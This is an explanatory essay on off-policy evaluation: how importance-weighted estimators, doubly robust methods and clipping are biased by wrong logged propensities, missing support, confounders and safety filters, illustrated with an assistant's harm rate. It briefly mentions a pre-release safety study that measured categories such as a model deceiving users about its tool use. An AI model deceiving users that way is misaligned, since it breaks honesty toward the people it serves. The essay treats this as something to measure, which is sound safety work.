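# Estimating safety from logs when the record of how they were made is wrong

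## What a log has to record before it can say how a different system would behave

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one decision-making system would perform from records that a different system produced. Search engines use it to compare ways of placing advertisements, medical researchers use it to compare rules for treating patients, and developers of language models have begun to use it on new models. It doesn't require anyone to run the new system. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, point out that live trials expose users to the new system's mistakes and that each system on trial needs its own share of the traffic. A log already exists, and developers can use the same one to evaluate many candidates. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of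 advertising on Microsoft's Bing search engine, frame the question as how the system would have performed if a different model had been running while the data were collected.

A log cannot directly show how a different system would behave, because it holds outcomes only for the actions the old system took. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues call this partial feedback in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, and contrast it with ordinary prediction problems. Once someone has labelled a photograph as a dog, that label is enough to mark any classifier's answer right or wrong. But if an assistant asked for permission before deleting a folder, its log contains the question and nothing about what the deletion would have done.

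A hypothetical assistant can either act on a request at once or ask first. One request in ten is risky. The old version acts on 10% of risky requests, and a new version would act on 50%. Acting on a risky request does harm 20% of the time, and asking first never does. On routine requests, both versions act 90% of the time and do no harm. Out of 100,000 requests, 10,000 are risky. The old version acts on 1,000 of these and does harm 200 times, so its log shows a harm rate of 0.2%. The new version would act on 5,000 and do harm 1,000 times, a rate of 1%. Using the log's rate as a forecast for the new version would therefore underestimate harm by a factor of five.

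### Weighting the records

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action given a context. Each version of the assistant is a policy. A language model together with its prompt and sampling settings is also a policy, where the context is the conversation so far and the action is the response. Sampling settings, such as temperature, top-p and top-k, determine how each token, or piece of text, is chosen from the model's scores. The logging policy produced the logged actions, and medical papers call it the behaviour policy. The target policy is the one whose results the analyst wants to know without running it.

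The propensity of a logged action is the probability with which the logging policy chose it in that context. The importance weight is the target policy's probability of the same action divided by the propensity. The old assistant acted on a risky request with probability 0.1, and the new assistant would have acted with probability 0.5, so the weight is 5. Each logged record of this kind counts five times in the estimate because the new assistant would produce such records five times as often.

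| Kind of record | Number in the log | Propensity | New assistant's probability | Weight | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, acted | 81,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Routine, asked first | 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Risky, acted | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 200 |
| Risky, asked first | 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 |

London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, work with four items for each decision: the context x, the action a, the propensity p and the outcome r. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) multiplies each logged outcome by its importance weight and takes the average over all n records:

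V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the target policy would take action a in context x. In most of this literature, r is a reward, such as a click, but the formula works equally well for harm if r is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise. For the assistant, the sum is 200 records times a weight of 5, or 1,000, and dividing by 100,000 gives the true rate of 1%.

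The estimator works because the logging policy's probabilities cancel, as Agarwal, Basu and colleagues show line by line. A context x and action a appear together in the log with frequency P(x) · π₀(a | x), where P(x) is how common the context is and π₀ is the logging policy. The estimator multiplies the pair's outcome, r(x, a), by π(a | x) / π₀(a | x), where π is the target policy. The two π₀ terms cancel and leave P(x) · π(a | x) · r(x, a), which is what the pair would contribute to the target policy's average. Adding up over all pairs gives the target policy's true rate.

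Such an estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true value, but the estimate from any single log can still be wrong. With 1,000 requests instead of 100,000, the assistant's log would contain two harmful records on average, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by half a percentage point.

Bottou and colleagues checked the method against live traffic on Bing, where an advertisement needs a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear above the search results. They multiplied the reserves by random numbers from a known distribution on 22 million result pages over five weeks, then reweighted the pages to estimate advertisements shown, clicks and revenue at other reserve levels. On a second slice of traffic they lowered the reserves by about 18%, and the measured figures closely matched the estimates. Because the team had built the randomisation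 and logged every draw, this was a test of IPS with a correct record.

### What has to hold

The cancellation fails if π₀(a | x) is zero. A policy's support is the set of actions it takes with probability above zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) defines full support as the requirement that the logging policy sometimes takes every action the target policy might take, in every context where it might take it. Suppose the old assistant had always asked first on risky requests. Its log would contain no harm, and the IPS estimate of the new assistant's harm rate would be 0%, however long the log. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimate falls short by the expected outcome on the unsupported actions, which here is the new assistant's entire 1% harm rate.

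Agarwal, Basu and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition that requires support only where the outcome is not zero. An action that never does harm can therefore be missing from the log without biasing an estimate of harm, but identifying those actions requires information that the log lacks. Their remedy is to deploy policies that give every action at least some small probability. This leads to a few poor recommendations in a recommender system, but in the assistant it would cause real harm. A minimum probability of 1% for acting would produce about 20 harmful outcomes in 100,000 requests, each with a weight of 50.

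IPS also needs accurate propensities, since an error in p causes an error in the weight. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues call it a very mild assumption that the probabilities are available, because the operator designed the logging policies and can store their code. London and Joachims expect that the logging policy may be impossible to recreate afterwards, because a recommender system combines many interdependent components. They assume only that the operator recorded the propensity of the chosen action at the time. This assumption is safer for any system with several components, although even a propensity recorded at the time describes only the component that logged it.

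The remaining condition is that there is no unrecorded confounder, meaning nothing missing from the log influenced both the action and the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) says that medical data must capture all the information clinicians use to make treatment decisions. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classic comparison of two kidney stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who do better under either treatment.

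Because the table includes stone size, we can calculate the propensities from the counts. Weighting by them gives a success rate of about 83% if every patient had surgery and 78% if every patient had the other procedure, which reverses the ranking. If nobody had recorded stone size, the same calculation would have produced the misleading figures.

The assistant's log has the same problem if it omits whether a request was risky. The analyst then sees that the old assistant acted on 82% of all requests and knows that the new one would act on 86%. Every action, harmful or not, gets a weight of 0.86 / 0.82, or about 1.05, and the estimated harm rate is 0.21%. Nothing in the log looks wrong, because 82% is the old assistant's true rate across all requests, but it is the wrong rate to use for risky ones.

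In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London (2023) ran a simulation with two million records and one hidden user trait. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) with estimated propensities picked the worse of two recommendation policies until the logging policy came close to choosing at random. They say the absence of confounders cannot be tested without further data or assumptions, and they prove that the standard checks on the other two conditions do not detect confounders.

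Randomisation is the usual protection against hidden factors. If the logging policy chose by a random draw whose odds depended only on the recorded context, nothing unrecorded can have influenced the choice. Both human and automated decisions can fail to meet this condition. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that clinicians act on what they see and on conversations that never reach the medical record. Automated policies at technology firms also depend on features that nobody logs, even though their inputs are all data.

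### Conversations and agents

The invented assistant makes one choice per request. For a sequence of choices, the importance weight is the product of the weights at each step, so an agent that took three actions with a weight of 5 each would have a total weight of 125. A language model's response is also a long sequence of choices, one per token, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that small differences between two models therefore accumulate until their responses barely overlap. They also note that many users cannot obtain the probabilities because the interface they use to reach the model does not return them.

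Agent logs also often lack a single logging policy. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) treat the logging policy as unknown because the runs in a log may come from different model configurations, prompting strategies and agent versions. If nobody stored the propensities, analysts can try to reconstruct them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this by fitting classifiers to a health coach's deployment logs. It evaluates each turn separately and does not claim to give an unbiased value for whole conversations.

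Anyone who can still run the new model can also generate fresh responses and score those, either alone or in combination with the weighted records. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) presents this option alongside weighting the logs. The prompts still come from the old log, so it must have recorded them correctly.

### Harm rates and training data

A safety estimate here is an estimated rate of harm, meaning the share of requests, turns or patients for which a policy would produce an outcome that somebody has defined as harmful. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a recent example from OpenAI. They had the model GPT-5.4 answer logged conversations afresh, and estimated how often per 100,000 turns it would misbehave in each of 20 categories, from sexual content to deceiving users about its use of tools. On that scale, if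 each request counts as one turn, the old assistant's rate is 200 and the new one's is 1,000. The rate depends on who or what judges the outcomes (another language model, in OpenAI's case), and it does not by itself distinguish a trivial harm from a grave one.

The same records can also be used to train policies. Sachdeva and colleagues describe logs as a cheap and plentiful source of training data, and a common way to train on them is to search for the policy with the best IPS estimate. An error in the record then misstates one system's harm rate and also biases the search toward policies that the error makes look better than they are.

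In their illustration, rewards range from −1 to 0, with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. IPS counts actions that the old system never took as zero, which is the best possible score on this scale. If the bad policy chooses such actions 60% of the time, and each is really worth −1, its estimated value is −0.1, the same as the good policy's, and no amount of further data separates them. For the assistant whose predecessor always asked first, a training procedure that minimised estimated harm would not penalise acting on every risky request without asking. The error would then show up in deployment, where it would harm users.

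Both uses depend on knowing how each logged action came about, and three parts of that record can be wrong or missing. The logged probability may differ from the probability that the action reached the user, for instance because a later filter rejected some of the policy's choices. The logged prompt or context may differ from what the system acted on, as when a developer revises a model's standing instructions mid-deployment and the log keeps only the latest version. The sampling settings may be missing or wrong, in which case the model's scores no longer determine how likely it was to produce the logged response.

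## How an error in the recorded probabilities changes the estimate

Suppose the old assistant's log records a propensity of 0.25 for acting on a risky request when the true propensity is 0.1, perhaps because a later filter turned some of its attempts to act into questions. The logged outcomes are still correct, including the 200 harmful ones. But each harmful record gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.25, or 2, when it should get 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. IPS therefore estimates the new assistant's harm rate as 200 × 2 / 100,000, or 0.4%, when the true rate is 1%.

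The error enters at the step where the logging policy's probabilities should cancel. If p is the recorded propensity and π₀ the true one, each pair of context and action now contributes

P(x) · π(a | x) · r(x, a) · ϱ(x, a), where ϱ(x, a) = π₀(a | x) / p(a | x)

If the record is right, ϱ is 1 and drops out. Otherwise, subtracting the true contribution and adding up over all pairs gives

Bias of IPS = E_π[ r(x, a) · (ϱ(x, a) − 1) ]

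where E_π is the average over contexts and the actions the target policy would take in them. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, derive this formula for clicks and other rewards. In the example, ϱ is 0.1 / 0.25, or 0.4. The new assistant would act on a risky request in 5% of all cases and do harm in 20% of those, so the bias is 0.05 × 0.2 × (0.4 − 1), or −0.6 percentage points.

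A propensity recorded too high makes the weight too small, so the estimate understates harm and a system that isn't safe enough may be released. If the propensity is recorded too low, the estimate overstates harm, which may hold back a system that is safe enough. For example, if the log gave 0.05, the weight would be 10 and the estimate 2%.

Only the propensities of harmful actions affect the IPS estimate, because r is zero for all other actions. The estimate can be badly wrong even when 99% of the log's propensities are exactly right, if the other 1% belong to the actions that did harm.

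Errors that average out to zero also cause bias because, as *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) explains, the propensity is in the denominator of a ratio. If half the risky records had a recorded propensity of 0.05 and half 0.15, the average propensity would be the correct 0.1, but the weights would be 10 and 3.3. Those weights would average 6.7, and the estimate would be 1.3%.

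The usual margin of error does not reveal the mistake, because the analyst computes it from the same weights. With the correct propensities, the 95% interval for the new assistant runs from about 0.86% to 1.14%. With 0.25 in the record, it runs from about 0.34% to 0.46%, which is narrower and excludes the true value. A longer log would narrow the interval further around the same wrong estimate.

### Dividing by the average weight

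Self-normalised IPS divides the IPS estimate by the average weight of the records. Swaminathan and Joachims's *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* starts from the fact that this average should be close to 1. If the logging policy has full support, the average of π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) over its choices equals the sum of the target policy's probabilities, which is 1. When a log happens to contain too many heavily weighted records, the average weight rises along with the estimate, and dividing by it removes part of the excess. The result is slightly biased in small logs but approaches the true value as the log grows.

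It also stays within the range of possible outcomes, which IPS doesn't always do. If a log of ten requests has one harmful record with a weight of 50, IPS estimates a harm rate of 500%. In training, IPS can instead make a policy's harm look too low. Swaminathan and Joachims show that a search for the policy with the lowest estimated loss can pick one that avoids the logged actions, because its weights are all zero and so is its estimated harm. They call this propensity overfitting, and it can happen even when the recorded probabilities are correct.

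For the assistant, the 90,000 routine records have a weight of 1 and the 1,000 risky records where it acted have a weight of 2. If the log gives a probability of 0.25 for acting, it gives 0.75 for asking first, so the other 9,000 records have a weight of 0.67. The average weight is 0.98, and dividing 0.4% by 0.98 gives 0.41%.

Self-normalising barely helps here because the error is confined to one kind of request. When the recorded propensities are wrong, the estimate approaches E_π[ϱ · r] / E_π[ϱ]. If ϱ were the same for every record, it would cancel and the estimate would be correct. But ϱ is 0.4 for the harmful records and 1 for most of the others, so the denominator stays close to 1.

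### Adding a model of outcomes

An analyst can also fit a model that predicts the outcome of any action in any context, and average its predictions over the actions the target policy would take. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. It doesn't use propensities, so errors in them don't affect it, but its accuracy depends on the model's. Suppose acting on a risky request does harm 20% of the time, but the model predicts 10% and is right about everything else. The direct method then gives 0.5%.

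A doubly robust estimator starts from these predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here r̂(x, a) is the predicted outcome of action a in context x, and r̂(x, π) is the average prediction over the target policy's actions in that context. In the assistant example, the first term is 0.5%. The model predicts 100 harmful outcomes among the 1,000 risky requests that the old assistant acted on, but the log contains 200. With the correct weight of 5, the 100 extra cases add 0.5 percentage points and bring the estimate to the true 1%. With the wrong weight of 2, they add 0.2 points, and the estimate is 0.7%.

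The bias follows from the same cancellation as before. Let Δ(x, a) be the model's error, r̂(x, a) − r(x, a), and suppose the analyst fitted the model on separate data. The first term averages to E_π[r + Δ]. The correction averages to E_π[ϱ · (r − r̂)], which is −E_π[ϱ · Δ]. Adding them and subtracting the true value, E_π[r], leaves

Bias of the doubly robust estimator = E_π[ (1 − ϱ(x, a)) · Δ(x, a) ]

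In the example this is 0.05 × 0.6 × (−0.1), or −0.3 percentage points. The bias is zero if either the propensities are right, which makes 1 − ϱ zero, or the outcome model is right, which makes Δ zero. This is why the method is called doubly robust. Dudík and colleagues point out that the other two methods are special cases of it. It reduces to IPS if the outcome model predicts zero everywhere, and to the direct method if the recorded propensities are infinite, because the correction is then zero.

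When both parts are wrong, the product can be smaller than either method's own error, as it is here, but this isn't guaranteed. If the recorded propensity is less than half the true one, ϱ is above 2 and the doubly robust estimate is further off than the outcome model alone. Two errors that each overstate harm can also combine to understate it. Suppose the log gives 0.05 for acting on risky requests and the model predicts 40% harm. IPS and the direct method both give 2%, which is twice the true rate. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same 2%, but the log contains 200 fewer harmful records than the model predicted. Subtracting that shortfall, with each record weighted by 10, brings the estimate to 0%.

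*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compares estimators on five datasets where a rule decides whom to treat under a fixed budget. With exact propensities, IPS had a bias above 10% of the true value in 6.3% of the test conditions. With propensities estimated from the data, that share rose to between 37% and 63%, depending on the estimation method. This was the largest deterioration in Li's tests, though the logging rule was unusually hard to reconstruct. The doubly robust estimator, which had a good outcome model to fall back on, hardly changed. Its typical error was 3.7% of the true value with exact propensities and 3.6% to 4.2% with estimated ones.

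Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, showed that a doubly robust estimator can do much worse than the outcome model alone when both of its models are wrong. They simulated a survey in which about half the people did not respond, and the task was to estimate the average answer for everyone, which was 210. Responding corresponds to the logged action. They gave the analyst distorted versions of the variables that determined both the answers and who responded, which made the natural propensity and outcome models wrong. The errors were hard to detect, because each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model and the usual checks revealed little. With 1,000 people per sample, the root-mean-square error was 1.7 for the outcome model alone, 12.1 for self-normalised weighting and 157 for the doubly robust estimator.

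The last two got worse with more data: with 200 people, their errors had been only 8.4 and 13.0. Kang and Schafer attribute much of this to a few very large weights, which come from people whose estimated probability of responding is close to zero. But the doubly robust estimator also had the largest median error, which such outliers hardly affect.

A reply, *Comment* (2007), objects that nobody had claimed doubly robust estimators would always outperform other estimators when both models are moderately wrong. It attributes the result to the highly variable weights and agrees that an outcome model alone may be preferable in such cases. In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) maintain that adding weights to a prediction can do more harm than good if the propensities are extreme or poorly estimated. The two sides therefore largely agree on how to handle a log whose weights are both large and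 doubtful.

Safety logs add another reason to expect the propensities and the predicted outcomes to be wrong together. If a log omits whether a request was risky, both are wrong for risky requests. The bias formula multiplies the two errors for each request before averaging, so errors that fall on the same requests produce more bias than errors that fall on different ones.

### Capping large weights

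Clipping replaces any weight above a chosen limit M with M. Swaminathan and Joachims explain that a smaller M makes the estimate vary less from log to log but increases its bias. With the correct propensities and M set to 3, the assistant's 200 harmful records each count three times instead of five, so the estimate is 0.6%.

Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on the size of the log. With 100,000 requests, clipping at 3 reduces the standard error from 0.07 to 0.04 percentage points but adds a bias of 0.4 points. With only 1,000 requests, the bias is the same, but the standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.42 points, and the total error (the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias) falls from 0.71 to 0.58. An advertiser might accept the bias when the log is that small. In an estimate of harm, though, the bias is always downward, because harm is never negative and so a smaller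 weight can only lower the total.

Clipping is in effect a deliberate version of the error in the assistant's log. The analyst would also get a weight of 3 if the log recorded a propensity of 0.17 instead of 0.1. Dudík and colleagues note that an analyst might choose to inflate the propensities slightly to get this reduction in variance.

Clipping therefore cannot correct a propensity recorded too high, because the wrong weight of 2 is already below the limit. It limits the effect of propensities recorded too low, but it also reduces large weights that are correct. Kang and Schafer advise against deleting the records with the largest weights, because those records are the most informative about the people whose data are missing. In a safety log, these records are the occasions when the old system did what the new one would do much more often.

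The table shows the results for three recorded values of the propensity for acting on a risky request. In all three cases, the outcome model predicts a harm rate of 10%, and the true rate is 1%.

| Method | Log gives 0.1 (correct) | Log gives 0.25 | Log gives 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 1% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Self-normalised IPS | 1% | 0.41% | 1.91% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
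| Doubly robust | 1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| IPS with weights capped at 3 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

### How many records the weighted log is worth

Large weights make a log less informative, since a few records then decide the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the importance weight of record i. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n, and if one record has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the measure to a technical report by Kong in 1992 and remarks that people have sometimes misused it since.

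With the correct propensities, the assistant's 100,000 records have an effective sample size of about 85,000. With the incorrect recorded propensity of 0.25, it is 98,000. The error makes the weights more equal, so the log looks more informative even though it is now misleading.

Even 85,000 is far too high. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, treats the squared distance of each outcome from the average as unrelated to the weights. For rare harms the two are closely related, because the harmful records are the ones with large weights. The IPS estimate of 1% has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, which is what an analyst would get by watching the new assistant handle about 20,000 requests. In general, if harm is rare and every harmful record has a weight of w, a log of n records estimates the harm rate about as precisely as watching n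 / w requests.

The effective sample size is more useful as a warning when the propensities are known to be right. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models on responses sampled from an outdated copy of the model, using importance weights to correct for the difference. They measured the effective sample size as a share of the records, which is 1 / E[w²] when the average weight is 1. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the weighted training stayed close to training on fresh responses until step 11, when this share fell below one half, and then diverged from it.

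Wrong propensities can reverse the relationship between effective sample size and error. In Li's benchmark, a low effective sample size computed from exact propensities was a fairly good sign of a large IPS error across different logging set-ups, although it was a poor guide to which of several policies to trust on a single log. Li then replaced everyone's propensity with the overall share of people treated, which makes weights look even where the true ones would be extreme. With this constant propensity, the quarter of conditions with the lowest effective sample size had a median error of 3.7%, and the quarter with the highest had a median error of 34.9%.

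### Rare harms and missing actions

A well-behaved system rarely takes the harmful actions an analyst most wants to know about, so those actions have small propensities. Suppose the old assistant acted on 0.1% of risky requests. In 100,000 requests, it would act on about ten risky ones and do harm about twice, and each harmful record would have a weight of 500. IPS would still be unbiased, but each harmful record would raise the estimate by half a percentage point. About one in seven such logs would contain no harmful records and give an estimate of 0%. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that small logs from a policy that chose uniformly among many actions also often gave extremely low or extremely high estimates, even though the propensities were correct.

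Small propensities also magnify errors in the record. If the log gives 0.002 instead of 0.001, the weight halves. The same absolute error in a propensity of 0.9 would change the weight by about 0.1%. Estimates of small propensities tend to be the least accurate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*, found on a large recommendation dataset that the items appearing least often had the lowest and most uncertain estimated probabilities.

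When an action's propensity is zero, no weighting can help, because the log has no record of that action. For the assistant that always asked first on risky requests, self-normalised IPS and clipping give 0%, just as IPS does. Sachdeva and colleagues stress that this error is bias, not excessive variance, so remedies for variance don't reduce it. The average weight in this case would be 0.95, because the log has no information about 5% of the new assistant's decisions. But wrong propensities can also bring the average below 1, as they did above, so the average alone isn't enough to tell which problem is present.

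The old assistant never acted on risky requests, so a doubly robust estimator would rely on the outcome model's predictions for them, with no logged outcomes to correct those predictions. The model would have to extrapolate from the requests on which the assistant did act. These were all routine and harmless, so the model could easily predict that acting on risky requests is harmless too.

Errors in the record can conceal missing support. Suppose the log gives a propensity of 0.0001 for an action the system never took. If that propensity were correct, the action would appear once on average in 10,000 risky requests, and more than a third of logs that size would not contain it at all. The formula's requirements therefore appear to hold, and the action's absence gives the analyst no particular reason to doubt the estimate.

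Sachdeva and colleagues propose three ways to train a policy when the log doesn't cover some actions. The developer can forbid those actions, fill in predicted outcomes for them, or consider only policies that rarely take them. Sachdeva and colleagues found the last particularly effective. None of the three shows what the missing actions would do. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) instead try the unsupported actions in live use, with as few trials as possible, and rely on the log for the rest. This supplies the missing information, but for the assistant it would again cause some real harm unless the trials take place in a sandbox.

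### Errors over a sequence of decisions

Because the weights multiply over a series of actions, so do the errors in them. The IPS estimate then averages to

E_π[ r · ϱ₁ · ϱ₂ · … · ϱ_T ]

where ϱ_t is the true propensity divided by the recorded one at step t, and T is the number of steps. Take the agent whose three actions should have a total weight of 125. If the log overstates each propensity as the assistant's did, the weights are 2 and the total is 8, about a sixteenth of what it should be.

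Much smaller errors can ruin the estimate when a response has many steps. Suppose the log overstates the probability of every chosen token in a 1,000-token response by 1%. The response's weight is then too small by a factor of 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. A harmful response that should have counted once would add almost nothing to the estimate. If the log understated the probabilities by the same factor, the response would count about 21,000 times and dominate the estimate.

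Errors in random directions partly cancel, so they do much less damage than a steady error of the same size, such as one from a wrong setting that affects every token. If the random errors are independent and typically about 1% per token in either direction, the weight of a 1,000-token response is typically off by a factor of about 1.4.

An error in a single token's recorded probability can also distort the estimate. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a paper on a multimodal model, reports that the software that generated responses during training sometimes gave a token a probability above 0.4, while the software that computed the updates gave the same token about 0.01. For the other tokens in the response, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001 on average. If a log recorded 0.01 for that token instead of 0.4, the weight of the entire response would be about 40 times too large.

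Long sequences are difficult to reweight even when the recorded probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the old and new models are so similar that weighting any one step alone would preserve 99% of the effective sample size. If that holds at each of 1,000 steps, whatever came before, then weighting the full sequence preserves only 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, and a log of 100,000 responses has an effective sample size of about four.

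*Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (Lee and Paik, 2024) describes a doubly robust estimator for sequences. At each step, the estimator predicts the outcomes still to come. It then corrects the prediction using what happened, and multiplies the correction by the product of all the weights up to that step. Accurate predictions need little correction, which limits the effect of errors in the recorded probabilities. When the predictions are inaccurate, a late correction still carries the accumulated error from every earlier propensity.

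Developers who train language models usually avoid multiplying the ratios together. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) explains that the standard practice is to weight each token by its own ratio, which keeps the weights stable. However, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a ratio corrects only the choice of the next token given the text so far, not the distribution of that text. For an agent, the estimate would describe how the new model behaves one step at a time in situations that the old model got into. It would leave out any added harm from the new model's own earlier choices leading it into more dangerous situations.

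## How recommender and advertising logs come to be wrong

When a reader opens a news site, one program gathers information about them, a second chooses an article, and others may replace that article before the page appears. The browser later reports whether the reader clicked. Each step can put an error into the log, and the faulty records usually look normal.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues ran into many of these errors while building Microsoft's Decision Service, which chooses content for websites, logs its choices and trains new policies on the log. On the MSN homepage, it chose at random a third of the time, so that the log would cover articles its current policy didn't favour. It raised the click rate above that of the MSN editors' ordering by more than 25% in one part of the page over two weeks, and by 5.3% in another part with ten times the traffic. It also beat the editors' choices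 by more than 30% on the website Complex, and raised revenue from TrackRevenue's advertising pages by 18%.

To find out how much logging errors would matter, the team split a day of real MSN records, using 80% to train a policy and the other 20% to test it. They introduced one error at a time into the training records and compared the policy's estimated performance on the two sets. With correct records, the two estimates agreed to within 5%.

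| Error | What the team changed | Factor between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | Overrode the chosen article in 10% of records | 3.0 |
| Choice leaked into the context | Added a feature marking the chosen article | 8.7 |
| Altered context | Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Missing context | Removed readers' demographic details | 2.4 |
| Uneven delays | Made clicks on two popular articles arrive early | 1.3 |

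These factors reflect both the error in the estimate and the damage to training, so evaluating a fixed policy with the same faulty log could give an error of a different size.

### Context that changes after the decision

Some logs store a link to a database entry instead of the values that the policy used. If another program then updates the entry, the analyst sees a context that didn't exist when the decision was made. At MSN, separate programs that predated the Decision Service could update readers' browsing histories and click statistics. Partly because TrackRevenue changed how it collected click statistics over time, the team needed several weeks to reproduce that one feature consistently.

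A wrong context can bias the estimate even if the stored propensity is right, because the analyst also uses the context to work out what the target policy would have done. Suppose the assistant's log links each request to a risk label, and another program later changes half of the risky labels to routine, including the labels on 100 harmful records. The new assistant acts on 90% of routine requests, so the analyst gives those 100 records a weight of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, instead of 5, which raises the estimated harm rate from 1% to 1.4%. An analyst who also recalculated the old assistant's propensity from the changed label would get a weight of 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, and an estimate of 0.6%.

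The largest factor in the table, 8.7, came from adding information that is not available when a policy makes its choice. If the context includes a mark on the article that the old policy chose, a new policy can learn to pick the marked article every time. IPS then counts every click in the log, divided by its propensity. If the old policy chose at random among ten articles, every click would count ten times, so the estimate would be ten times the real click rate. Once the new policy is live, there is no mark to follow. A search for the policy with the lowest estimated harm would find one that always avoids the marked action.

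### Filters between the choice and the user

MSN's editors sometimes lock an article in place, for instance during breaking news. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues report that typical systems then record only the editors' article, but with the probability of the algorithm's choice. London and Joachims call such changes downstream filtering and have devised a test for it. Filtering can also be accidental. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation for Learning to Rank with Business Rules*, Jakimov, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that shows an item only if its picture loads in time, which may not happen for new items.

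The assistant's wrong propensity of 0.25 could arise in the same way. The old assistant chooses to act on 25% of risky requests, and a guard, a separate program that checks its choices, changes 60% of those choices to asking first. The other 40% go through, so the assistant acts on 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%, of risky requests. If the log records 0.25, the probability before the guard's changes, IPS again gives 0.4% instead of 1%.

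However, 0.4% is the right answer if the new assistant will run behind the same guard. It would try to act on 5,000 risky requests, the guard would let 2,000 through, and 400 of those would cause harm. Logs from the Decision Service suit this kind of estimate because they record the algorithm's own choice, and the probability of that choice, at the moment of decision, whatever happens later. The analyst can then treat the filters as part of the environment, provided the filters will treat the new policy's choices in the same way. Estimating the harm without the guard requires the probability of the action that reached the user.

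Jakimov and colleagues, who work on Amazon Music's recommendations, show how to calculate that probability when the rules are known. Their method goes through every choice the policy could have made, applies the rules to each, and adds up the probabilities of the choices that lead to the same result. For the assistant, this gives a probability of 0.1 (0.25 × 0.4) for acting and 0.9 (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) for asking. They tested the method in a simulation with 50,000 rankings of ten items, in which a rule moved an unpopular item to first place 95% of the time. The rule biased the estimates of a new policy's clicks, and the method brought them back to the true average of two clicks per ranking.

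For the assistant, using the corrected propensity of 0.1 for every risky request assumes the guard blocks attempts at random. A real guard would be more likely to block the most dangerous ones. Suppose it blocks every attempt on 6,000 of the 10,000 risky requests and none on the other 4,000. The log again contains 1,000 actions on risky requests and 200 harms. But without the guard, the new assistant would also act on 3,000 of the requests the guard used to block. If half of those actions did harm, the true harm rate would be 1.9%, but the estimate from the corrected propensity would still be 1%.

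In this case the log lacks support for acting on the blocked requests. If it also omits what the guard reacted to, that information is an unrecorded confounder, and the analyst cannot tell which requests were blocked. Jeunen and London note that researchers often leave the no-confounder assumption unstated because the operator usually controls the logging policy, but that control may not extend to a guard. Jakimov and colleagues suggest applying rules with high probability instead of always, so that every result remains possible. This is often acceptable for a rule that promotes a song, but a safety guard applied this way would have to let some dangerous actions through.

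In large advertising systems, the steps after a model ranks the candidates may be too complicated to reconstruct. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond IPS*, a study from Meta, that auctions, audience targeting, caching and business rules can all change which advertisement appears. Operators typically don't log propensities for the final result, and it isn't clear how to define them. The researchers instead trained a classifier to tell which policy an advertisement came from, and calculated importance weights from its output.

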